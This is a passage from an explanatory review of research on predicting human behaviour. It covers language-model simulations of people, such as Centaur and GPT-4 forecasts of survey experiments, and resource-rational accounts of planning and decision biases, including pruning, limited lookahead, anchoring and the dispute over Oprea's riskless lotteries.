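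A different objection is that Centaur explains nothing even when it predicts well. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's output resembles human behaviour but does not stay within the limits that theories of human learning propose.

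Binz and colleagues had themselves described turning Centaur into a theory as the next step and given an example of how it might help. People in one experiment chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest a strategy that people might be using. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this strategy didn't, and used them to make a simple correction that let people weigh the number of good ratings against the experts' reliability. The result was a formula that a person can read and that fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

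Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the shortcut tests did not refute the wider research programme. They covered only four tasks, and Centaur did best with the full text. But he thought they had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science before publication.

### Predicting the results of experiments

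Language models do better at predicting how a whole group will respond to a change. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all. The experiments measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's answers. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without each change, and took the difference between the answers as its prediction of the effect.

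The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it. For a second set of 606 effects from very large studies, the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

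GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't penalise. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 54%. A model that doubles every effect would forecast 58%, yet its correlation with the true effects across many experiments could still be 1. Its avoidable log loss here would be 0.0033 nats per person, compared with 0.0032 for a model that forecast no effect, so by this measure predicting the right direction gives no advantage if the forecast doubles the size of the effect.

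Predictions are also less reliable for interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, and GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) reports a similar weakness. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the expensive product more often as a treat than as a replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to do so.

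According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. To test whether this held for the models, the researchers varied price and quality and measured how much the models' choices changed. They could do this for ten models, with five kinds of prompt each. Both sensitivities moved in the expected direction in only 26% of these 50 combinations. Both moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one moved as expected in the rest.

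This matters to anyone who uses such a model to make predictions. Suppose a model and a group of shoppers both buy the fancy jam 60% of the time when it is a treat. If the shoppers barely respond to price in that case but the model still does, the model will buy the jam less often than they do once the shop raises the price. The test's results conflict with a theory of human choice and with earlier studies, but the test did not compare them with people's answers to the same questions.

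### Writing the biases into a simulator

Instead of hoping that a model has learned the right biases, its designers can specify them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with equations for how people change their minds. One of these, Grether's model, modifies Bayes' rule with two exponents:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

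Suppose a judge thinks the odds of guilt are 1 to 4 and then hears evidence that is eight times as likely if the defendant is guilty. With both exponents at 1, the judge follows Bayes' rule, and the probability of guilt rises from 20% to 67%. If α is 0.5, the judge partly neglects the starting odds and reaches 80%. If β is 0.5, the judge underreacts to the evidence and reaches 41%.

In the experiment, language models played the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. When the prompt included the equations, large models could approximately follow them, but small models could not. Reinforcement learning on the equations reduced the small models' error by 26.5% for exponent values not used in training. This error apparently measures the distance from the equations' answers, not from what a person would believe.

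The method lets designers produce a judge with any chosen bias, which is useful for training. Small models trained to persuade a variety of judges changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on perfect Bayesians. But researchers still need to find out which exponents describe real people, and how many people each pair describes.

### General ability or behavioural data?

General ability clearly helps models predict people. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) measured how well forecasts of one large experiment correlated with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 experts. Ability also helps a model use behavioural data. Binz and colleagues trained a smaller version of Centaur on the same choices, starting from a Llama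 model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It predicted behaviour well in experiments like those it was trained on, but was less reliable in unfamiliar ones.

But ability alone doesn't seem to be enough. Adding behavioural data to the same Llama model reduced its loss from 0.58 to 0.44, and the equivalent step for Cross-Centaur reduced the loss by about half a nat or more. Without such data, the more capable models of 2024 predicted more rational choices between gambles, and GPT-4 overestimated the effects even in experiments it predicted successfully. Models seem to learn the direction of a bias more reliably than its strength from text about people, and log loss depends on both.

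This complicates Cohen's claim that shared biases are impossible to miss when watching people. Models trained mainly on what people write can miss these biases, or at least fail to use them in a forecast. Models trained on people's choices do better, and five days of training on one processor was enough to make a large difference. A capable system that needed to predict people could therefore correct much of its error with little compute, if it had records of what they did.

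## Can planning biases be derived from shortcuts that save time and memory?

Cohen's fourth claim was that a model of human planning would produce people's shared biases by itself, as long as it took the obvious shortcuts that save time and memory. If so, anyone building a predictor could use a description of what people want and which shortcuts they take instead of a catalogue of biases. The claim is easy to defend after the fact, because for almost any known bias someone can think of a shortcut that would cause it. A stricter test is whether shortcuts predict people's mistakes before anyone has observed them.

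Psychologists usually describe planning as a search through a tree. Each *node* is a situation that the planner could reach, and each branch from it is an action. Someone who faces eight choices in a row, with two options each time, could be in 2 situations after the first choice, 4 after the second and 256 after the eighth. That makes 510 nodes in all, and a ninth choice would roughly double that number. In chess, with about thirty options per turn, two players can each make two moves in about 810,000 ways.

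A planner can save memory by taking more time. If it explores the tree one level at a time, it examines each node once but has to remember 256 unfinished plans by the end. Alternatively, it could use *iterative deepening*, following one path at a time to a depth of one, then starting again and going to a depth of two, and so on. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) explain in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that this method only has to keep track of the current plan, but visits the same nodes repeatedly. In the eight-choice tree, it makes 1,004 visits instead of 510. A planner with little memory might therefore search differently from one with little time.

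### Putting a price on thinking

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot compare every option, so they search until they find one that is good enough. His theory of *bounded rationality* left open how good is good enough, and which shortcuts suit a given problem. Computer scientists later treated this as a decision in its own right, in which a program chooses its next calculation much as it would choose an action. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a similar approach to the human mind, *resource-rational analysis*. It assumes that people think in whatever way maximises

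expected value of the chosen action − cost of the thinking

Suppose the first ten minutes of comparing flights save a traveller $20 on average, the next ten save $5 and the next ten save $1. If ten minutes of the traveller's time are worth $3, the best strategy is to stop after twenty minutes and accept a ticket that is slightly too expensive on average.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on who the traveller is compared with. The traveller does worse than someone who loses nothing by taking time to think, but no worse than anyone else for whom thinking time is a loss.

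The table shows how much work some common shortcuts save in the eight-choice tree, and what can go wrong.

| Shortcut | Nodes examined | Bias it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 510 | None |
| Stop after seven steps | 254 | Myopia, or neglect of distant consequences |
| Drop one of the first two branches after a large loss | 256 | Missing gains that lie behind losses |
| Overlook one of the first two options | 255 | Missing good options |
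| Plan to a familiar halfway point, then plan the rest | 60 | Detours through familiar points |
| Repeat an old plan | 0 | Habits that outlast their reasons |

Dropping a branch leaves the 255 nodes on the other side to search, plus the node where the loss was found. Planning in two halves means searching two trees, each four choices deep with 30 nodes.

Stopping a step early, dropping a branch and overlooking an option each save about half the work. A theory based only on how much effort is saved can't predict which of them people will use, although each leads to different mistakes.

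### Abandoning a path after a loss

A planner must choose between two paths of three steps each. Path A brings −70, +140 and +20, for a total of 90. Path B brings +20, −20 and +20, for a total of 20. Path A is better, but a planner that stops exploring a path after a large loss doesn't consider the gains that follow the −70, so it chooses path B. Psychologists call this shortcut *pruning*.

A planner may prune only some of the time. If it stops after a large loss with probability s, and counts whatever it hasn't examined as zero, then on average it values path A at

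−70 + (1 − s) × 160

This is less than 20, the value of path B, when s is above 0.44.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people plan this way. They had 46 volunteers learn a map of six boxes. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed number of pence. The volunteers then started from a random box and tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. The largest gain was always 140 pence, but the largest loss was 70 for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the rest. When the largest loss was 140, an equally good route always avoided it, so volunteers could prune without earning less. When it was 70, pruning often meant giving up a larger gain.

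A model that searched the whole tree favoured the same action as the volunteer in 77% of choices, and the best model did so in 91%. The best model included a chance of stopping the search at any move, a separate chance of stopping after a large loss, and an attraction to boxes that had led to rewards. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. The researchers calculated these percentages from the same choices they used to fit the models, but a model comparison that penalised complexity still favoured pruning.

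People might also avoid path A because they give losses more weight than equal gains. Huys and colleagues estimated that their volunteers gave the largest loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain. At that weight, path A is still worth 62 and path B only 12, so loss aversion would explain choosing path B only if the weight exceeded 2.4. In the experiment too, adding pruning improved the model even after the researchers allowed for loss aversion.

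So far this supports Cohen, since a simple shortcut accounts for a mistake that most of the volunteers tended to make. But the volunteers did not use the shortcut as resource-rational analysis would suggest. Suppose a planner has seen the −70 on path A and already knows that path B is worth 20. Examining the other two nodes on path A could raise the planner's earnings by 70 if they contain a large gain. If the effort of examining each node is equivalent to losing 1 point, looking further is worthwhile when the chance of such a gain is above 3%. People should therefore prune mainly where large gains rarely follow large losses. Yet Huys and colleagues found no difference in the tendency to prune between the group that lost nothing by it and those that lost a lot. They concluded that pruning is a reflex that large losses trigger whether or not it helps.

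Perhaps the reflex suits ordinary life because a path that starts with a disaster usually isn't worth exploring. But if the result had been the opposite, we could have explained it just as easily by saying that people adapt to the task at hand.

People do prune sensibly in some tasks. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025), 57 younger and 50 older adults steered a spaceship between planets, trying to collect as much fuel as possible in three moves. One button always led to the next planet. The other usually led to a particular planet further away, but sometimes landed the ship on one of that planet's neighbours. A full plan has to consider four outcomes at each step, which makes 84 nodes over three steps. Ignoring the unlikely landings leaves 14 nodes. Model comparisons indicated that participants ignored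 them, a strategy the researchers describe as highly efficient in this task.

### Looking less far ahead and relying on habit

Sass and colleagues also found that people planned fewer than the three available steps, and that this tendency was stronger in older adults. The resulting mistakes depend on how many steps ahead a person looks. Someone who looks one step ahead compares −70 with +20 and takes path B, while someone who looks two steps ahead compares 70 with 0 and takes path A.

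A planner that has the same chance of stopping at every step behaves, on average, as if it discounted later outcomes. If the chance is 20%, an outcome four steps later gets a weight of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. This is exponential discounting, so it would not produce the switch in the chocolate example.

In more complicated games, skill depends partly on looking further ahead. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Bas van Opheusden and others on a version of noughts and crosses with a 4-by-9 board, in which players try to get four in a row. The researchers built a model that scores a position by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising moves first and discards the weak ones. It also overlooks some patterns at random, so that it makes human-like mistakes. When they fitted the model to individual players,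 they found that experts looked further ahead than novices and overlooked fewer patterns.

A planner that stops early still has to estimate the value of the situations beyond that point. It can do this from habit, using the value each situation has usually had in the past. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) combined planning and habit in this way in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. Their model acts purely on habit when it does no planning, and it depends less on habit the further ahead it plans. Kool et al. (2018) describe the competition between planning and habit as a trade-off, since planning is more accurate but takes more effort.

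In the box experiment, people in one box could lose 20 by moving to a second box that gave access to the large gain, or win 20 by moving to a third. With at least two moves left, they correctly took the small loss about 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the large gain, but they still chose the losing move about 40% of the time. Pruning alone did not predict this mistake. To account for it, Huys and colleagues also had to model people's attraction to boxes that had led to rewards.

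### Breaking a task into parts

People also make planning easier by choosing a subgoal. Correa and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office but rarely walks directly between them. Planning a route to a familiar café and continuing from there may be easier, even if the walk is slightly longer.

They turned this idea into a theory that selects the subgoals that best balance short routes against little computation. To test it, they had 806 people learn their way around networks of eight places, using 30 different networks. The participants then named a place they would visit on the way from one point to another. Their choices fitted this theory better than two rival accounts of why people divide tasks, but the choices fitted a simple rule that favours places lying on many of the shortest routes even more closely. People also largely agreed with one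 another. When people were asked to choose subgoals, each person's choices correlated at 0.71, on average, with the overall choices for the same network.

But the principle of saving effort can't predict people's subgoals without an assumption about how they search. The theory predicted much the same subgoals as the simple rule when it assumed iterative deepening, but often predicted different ones when it assumed the method that explores one level at a time. For a planner that wanders at random, a subgoal can increase the work, because the planner might have reached the destination without passing through it.

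The experiment gives little evidence that people took detours. People who more often chose subgoals took shorter routes. When several routes were equally short, people took one that agreed with the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. This preference slightly helps predict which route people take, but it isn't a bias, because the routes are equally good.

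A model may learn this shortcut without an explicit description of it. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks develop human-like preferences for subgoals as they learn to navigate such networks of places. This fits Cohen's expectation that models of shared tendencies would arise naturally, although this tendency may not lead to mistakes.

Once people have solved part of a task, they can also store the solution. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, using a similar task that required three to five moves. Participants received no instructions on how to approach it, as Daniel et al. (2015) point out in *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*. They pruned, divided the task into parts and reused earlier solutions. They divided it efficiently, but still pruned within the parts even when this cost them money.

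They also came to favour particular sequences of moves, which differed from person to person. So a shortcut that everyone uses can leave people with different habits. Two drivers may both save effort by repeating the first acceptable route they found, and end up on different roads for years. Knowing the shortcut helps predict that each driver will repeat a route, but predicting which route requires a record of their trips.

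### Leaving things out of the mental picture

The shortcuts so far reduce the number of plans that people consider. People can also simplify the problem before they start planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a mental picture of a task with the highest value of

results of acting on the plan − number of details in the picture

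In the experiments, people guided a dot through a maze and lost one point for each step. An obstacle is therefore worth including in a person's mental picture of the maze only if leaving it out would make the trip more than one step longer.

In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings generally matched the theory's predictions. The researchers then designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. People remembered these better than obstacles the theory classed as irrelevant. The theory still helped explain people's memories after the researchers accounted for those of two other groups, one that saw the same patterns without planning and one that followed a trail through the maze. The results were therefore not just due to how the mazes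 looked or which way people had moved.

The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data, so this is among the strongest evidence that a theory of saved effort can predict behaviour in advance. However, the predictions were about what people noticed, and the experiments did not test whether leaving an obstacle out of the mental picture led to the expected mistakes. The theory also does not explain how people find a good mental picture. The researchers' program planned a route for every combination of the seven obstacles, 128 in all, which is far more work than planning once with all of them.

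*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to driving. A driver who is overtaking could think only about the car in front, or also about cars in the passing lane. Ignoring the passing lane makes planning easier but could lead to a crash. The researchers estimate attentional biases from people's behaviour, so they use the theory to interpret data rather than to predict every oversight from the effort of thinking.

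### Estimating how long people think

A predictor can also treat the amount of thinking as an unknown and infer it from behaviour. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, developed a general way to do this. They start with a planning method that can stop at any time and still choose an action. The model runs the method and records the probability of each action after every step of planning. It then finds how often a person must stop after each number of steps to best explain their choices. This gives

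P(a) = Σ P(person stops after n steps) × P(a after n steps of planning)

where the sum runs over possible values of n.

Suppose someone looks only one step ahead 30% of the time and considers the whole path otherwise. Offered paths A and B, this person takes path B 30% of the time. If the loss on path A comes at the end instead, the path brings +140, +20 and −70. The total is still 90, but the first step now looks good too, so the person always takes path A.

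The noisily rational model uses only the totals, so it has to predict the same behaviour in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, its best prediction is a 15% probability of path B in both, which gives an average log loss of 0.42 nats. A model that accounts for how often the person stops early has an average loss of 0.31 nats.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents looking for exits in a maze, speakers describing colours, and chess players. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's next move, the colour being described, or the chess player's next move.

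| Model | Maze | Language | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least thinking | 5% | 83.3% | 42.06% |
| Fixed amount of thinking | 16% | 83.0% | 43.64% |
| Main alternative | 20% | 83.9% | 43.77% |
| Inferred amount of thinking | 44% | 84.0% | 44.17% |

In the maze test, the agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 planning steps, and the model identified these almost perfectly. This result is impressive but not surprising, since the agents used the same planning method that the model assumed. It shows that the model can recover how much an agent plans when it has the right description of the planner.

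The language test used a game in which one person describes one of three colours and another has to pick it out. Speakers may simply name the colour or also consider how the listener will interpret the word. For example, a speaker might call a shade "blue" because "purple" would fit one of the other shades better. The model treated each round of such reasoning as a step of thought. It predicted the intended colour about as well as a Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped players by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped games by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

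In chess, the alternative adjusted how much the search relied on first impressions. Inferring how long the search ran instead improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Maia, which was trained on far more data, matched over half of the human moves in its own tests, though these used different positions. So modelling time limits doesn't seem to make up for having few records of human play.

The inferred amounts appear meaningful, since they were higher for stronger chess players, stronger opponents and games with more time per move. In the language game, the model inferred that the weakest players just named the colour, while stronger players sometimes also considered the listener. Even where these estimates barely improve the predictions, they could help explain why people make mistakes.

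### Could researchers have picked the right shortcut in advance?

A shortcut has to save effort to be plausible, but many shortcuts do. The next table shows which path different planners choose when the three outcomes of path A are reordered and path B stays the same.

| Path A | Full search | Prunes after a large loss | Looks two steps ahead | Counts losses 2.5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
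| −70, +140, +20 | A | B | A | B |
| +20, −70, +140 | A | B | B | B |
| +140, +20, −70 | A | A | A | B |

In the top row, the planner that prunes and the planner that looks two steps ahead each examine four of the six nodes, so they save the same effort, but they make opposite choices.

Kuperwajs and colleagues write that researchers came up with shortcuts such as pruning and limited depth by intuition, then tested them on behaviour. For example, in an earlier study with the same kind of task, the spaceship researchers assumed that people considered every outcome but looked fewer steps ahead. They found the evidence for pruning only after adding it to their models and comparing the models with people's choices.

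Theories can also explain shortcuts that psychologists had already discovered, such as pruning. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model that explores the parts of a tree where more planning is most likely to help, and uses habitual values for the rest. In simulations, the model prunes without a separate rule for pruning.

Psychologists at Princeton and elsewhere came closer to predicting the shortcut in advance. Their study is one of the few attempts to derive human planning from an optimal strategy that Kuperwajs and colleagues review. People chose routes through a network whose gains and losses were hidden. They could click on a stop to see what it was worth, but had to wait three seconds before clicking again. This let the researchers observe each step of the planning and set how much time it took.

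The researchers worked out the best way to search in three versions of the task. When the large amounts were at the first stop on each path, the best strategy was to check the first stops before looking further. When the large amounts were at the last stop, it was better to follow a path to its end. When they could be anywhere, it was best to continue along whichever path looked most promising. The 298 participants changed how they searched to match. The researchers derived the strategy for each version from the theory, without using data on which strategy people used, although they did use the data to estimate how burdensome people found a click.

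When people were free to click on any stop, they worked forwards from the start more than the theory predicted. In the version where large amounts could be anywhere, about 92% of their clicks followed on from a stop they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the optimal strategy. This did little harm, but the model predicted people considerably better once the researchers added a preference for working forwards. They suggest that people may find it harder to imagine events out of order, which is plausible but was not part of the original theory.

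Research on the game four in a row has found something similar. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers trained a neural network to predict people's moves, then looked for moves that it predicted better than the planning model did. They found several tendencies that the planning model lacked, including a preference for certain openings. Kuperwajs and colleagues also say that no theory yet describes human planning in chess step by step.

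These theories are particularly weak on memory. Most of them only penalize each step of thought by a fixed amount, so they would not predict a bias caused by forgetting half of a plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues list the best way to search with a limited memory as an open question. The clicking experiment removed much of the burden on memory by keeping the values on the screen.

Cohen's imitator would learn from records of what people did, so unlike a psychologist working from theory alone, it wouldn't have to choose the right shortcut in advance. Learning one simple rule could improve its predictions in many situations. But it could identify the shortcut only if the records included situations in which the candidates lead to different choices. When the large loss comes last, for example, a person who prunes, a person who looks two steps ahead and a person who considers everything all take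 path A. An imitator that had seen only such choices would have to guess what the person does when the loss comes first.

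## Do shortcuts also explain biases about risk, delay and numbers?

In most of the planning experiments, people could learn exactly what each move would win or lose. In ordinary life, they have to estimate how likely an outcome is, what it is worth and how much a delay matters. They make repeatable errors in these estimates too, and psychologists and economists have tried to derive several of these errors from limits on time and mental precision.

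### Stopping an estimate early

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to whatever number came first. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 for people who saw the 10 and 45 for people who saw the 65.

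In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues explained anchoring as a sensible way to save time. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and makes small adjustments. Early adjustments remove more of the error than later ones, so at some point another adjustment isn't worth the time.

Suppose a seller asks $100 for a lamp worth $60. A buyer estimates its worth by starting at $100 and adjusting down, and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Every dollar of error costs the buyer 10 cents, and every adjustment takes 10 cents' worth of time. Adjusting stops being worthwhile when the gap falls below $5, so the buyer makes ten adjustments and ends up $4.29 too high. If time costs twice as much, the buyer stops after seven adjustments, $8.39 too high. The bias should therefore grow with the cost of time and shrink with the cost of error.

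Lieder and colleagues tested this by varying the penalties for time and for error independently. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high, whether they or the researchers had supplied the anchor. This is good evidence that people respond to the penalties, but it doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune.

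### Imagining the extremes

Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu applied similar reasoning to rare but extreme outcomes. Someone who judges a gamble by imagining a few possible results could easily miss a rare one that matters a great deal. To prevent this, their model imagines each outcome with a frequency proportional to

probability × distance from the average outcome

A person offered a 10% chance of $100 would win $10 on average. Winning has a probability of 0.1 and is $90 from that average, while winning nothing has a probability of 0.9 and is $10 from it. Multiplying probability by distance gives 9 for both outcomes, so the person imagines each one half the time. The person then gives the imagined wins less weight to correct for imagining them too often.

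The correction works well only with many imagined outcomes. With three, the person values the gamble at $21 on average, and a 90% chance of $100 at $79. With ten, the averages are about $12 and $88. The model thus reproduces the way people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and predicts that the distortion will shrink as people think for longer. (In this example, the method is only efficient for people who think for a while. With three imagined outcomes its typical error is $33, compared with $17 for imagining outcomes at their true frequencies. With ten, it has the smaller error.)

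The researchers found that the more extreme an event was, the more people overestimated its frequency. In memory experiments by Christopher Madan and colleagues, people who had seen an extreme and a middling outcome equally often also tended to judge the extreme one more frequent.

### Correcting for rough impressions

Another group of theories attributes biases to noise in cognition. Woodford (2022) notes in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* that standard theory implies a person's choice between gambles should be perfectly predictable. Real choices vary, and Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford argued in 2021 that the same noise could cause both this variation and people's dislike of small gambles.

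In their model, the mind forms a noisy impression of each amount of money, on a scale where pairs of amounts with the same ratio are the same distance apart. An unusually large impression is probably partly noise, so the best guess is somewhat closer to a typical amount. Moving both amounts towards the typical one makes the ratio between them seem smaller.

Suppose someone must choose between $10 for certain and a 58% chance of a larger prize. The gamble pays more on average once the prize exceeds $17.24, which is 1.72 times the sure amount. If the person's impressions preserve only 80% of the logarithmic distance between the two amounts, that ratio feels like 1.72^0.8, or 1.55, and the prize seems too small. The prize has to reach $19.76 before the person is equally likely to choose either option.

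Because only the ratio matters, doubling both amounts should leave choices unchanged. Noisier people should also be more averse to risk. In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, choices depended mainly on the ratio, as predicted. Ferdinand Vieider's *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* applies the same idea to probabilities as well as amounts and derives the main patterns of prospect theory from it.

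There is separate evidence that noise in people's mental calculations affects their decisions. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) studied decisions that required people to combine several ambiguous cues. They found that most of the shortfall from ideal performance came from imprecise calculations rather than biased ones.

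Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson used noise to explain impatience. They assume that people don't mind waiting, but forecast the value of future events with an error that grows with the delay. People allow for the error by moving each forecast towards zero. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, this produces the hyperbolic formula from the chocolate example, amount / (1 + k × days), but k now measures how quickly forecasts deteriorate. With k at 1.5, two chocolates tomorrow are worth 0.8 of a chocolate today, so the person takes one today. Halving the variance of the error halves k, which raises that value to 1.14, so the person waits. People who forecast better should therefore seem more patient. In 2020, Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui found a related link between how randomly people chose and how steeply they discounted.

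However, the model shrinks future gains and losses by the same factor, so it doesn't predict gain–loss asymmetry, the most common inconsistency in the 61-country survey of discounting.

### Heuristics that a limited learner finds

The theories described so far assume a particular procedure. Marcel Binz, Samuel Gershman, Eric Schulz and Dominik Endres (2022) instead let a neural network learn its own. They trained it on many choices between two options with several attributes, and penalised strategies that took a lot of information to describe. This penalty is close to the minimum description length test, applied to the decision-maker.

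The network learned two rules that psychologists had already proposed. When it had information about which attributes mattered most, it used a single one to decide, like someone who picks a phone by its battery life alone. When it had information only about whether more of each attribute was good or bad, it gave them all equal weight. When it had neither, it learned to weigh several attributes. In three experiments, people changed strategies in much the same way.

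This theory comes closer than the others to Cohen's expectation that models of shared biases would arise naturally, because nobody gave the network a list of heuristics. But the network learned rules that suited its training problems. A network would need to train on problems like the ones people face to learn the rules people use.

### The dispute over riskless lotteries

If people overweight small chances because gambles are hard to evaluate, they should make similar mistakes about things that are equally hard to evaluate but involve no risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The set was offered both as a lottery, which paid the contents of one random box, and as a "mirror", which paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain.

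People usually value a 10% chance of a gain at more than its average payoff and a 90% chance at less. For losses, they accept too little risk when the loss is unlikely and too much when it is likely. Oprea found this *fourfold pattern* in the lotteries, and it was 97% as strong in the mirrors. Loss aversion was 80% as strong in the mirrors, although no loss was possible at the values where it appeared. People who showed the patterns strongly in one format tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of people showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

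Simpler numbers made little difference, so Oprea doubts that arithmetic was the obstacle. He thinks people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and settle for a rough valuation. He also cites his work with Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, which found hyperbolic discounting in similar tasks that involved no delay.

In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and blamed confusing instructions. Three-quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

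Confusion could produce the fourfold pattern if some people mistook the mirrors for lotteries or answered more or less at random. Random answers on a scale from $0 to $25 average $12.50, which is far above the correct value for a 10% chance ($2.50) and far below the one for a 90% chance ($22.50). The critics argued that such noise also explains the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, in a revised abstract that Wu (2025) posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

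In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people received feedback. Among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still showed the pattern, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong. About 75% of all departures from the correct value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

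That last figure is weak evidence, because someone answering at random would overvalue a 10% chance and undervalue a 90% chance about nine times in ten. Oprea largely accepts this, writing in his *Reply to Data Colada* that he designed the mirrors to measure what his critics call measurement error, including fairly random answers. The remaining disagreement is about whether earlier experiments contained as much of this error. Some results from those experiments can't be due to guesswork. When people in 1979 chose between a 0.1% chance of 6,000 and a 0.2% chance of 3,000, for example, 73% chose the larger prize, while guessing would have produced an even split.

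Later experiments with such choices between two options had conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically. Data Colada describes one by Wu in which people treated the two very differently.

The largest follow-up, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), had more than 4,000 participants. In one experiment, 1,200 people chose between a plainly stated amount and a set of tickets, in a format modelled on Oprea's. The stated amount was $1 more than the average value of the tickets in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so anyone who always took the more valuable option would choose the stated amount 50% of the time.

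| | Chose the stated amount over a lottery | Chose the stated amount over a riskless set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| With reminders that riskless tasks had no risk | 76% | 53% |
| People with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |
| People with some errors | 75% | 58% |

When people understood the riskless tasks, their apparent risk aversion in those tasks nearly disappeared, but their aversion to real risk did not. In another experiment, people described each option before choosing. They mistook 12% of the riskless tasks for risky ones, and in those tasks they chose the stated amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% otherwise.

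These results make it hard to argue that difficulty alone produces risk aversion. Even with reminders, people chose the less valuable riskless option 27% of the time, but these mistakes had little consistent direction. Bernheim and colleagues didn't test losses, so their results don't address Oprea's findings on loss aversion or the half of the fourfold pattern that involves losses.

The results don't refute the theory of noisy impressions either. In the same experiment, 70% of people said they made calculations in riskless tasks, compared with 50% in risky ones. Someone who calculates doesn't need to rely on a rough impression of $10 and $17, so noise could affect choices between lotteries but have little effect on their riskless mirrors. Bernheim and colleagues conclude only that errors in riskless tasks don't reliably show that the matching risky choices are mistakes.

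In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) disputes Oprea's reasoning rather than his data. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns in prospect theory were rational or limited to risk. In 1979 they compared people's responses to money with responses to brightness, loudness and temperature. Wakker therefore sees complexity as a cause of these patterns, not a replacement for the theory.

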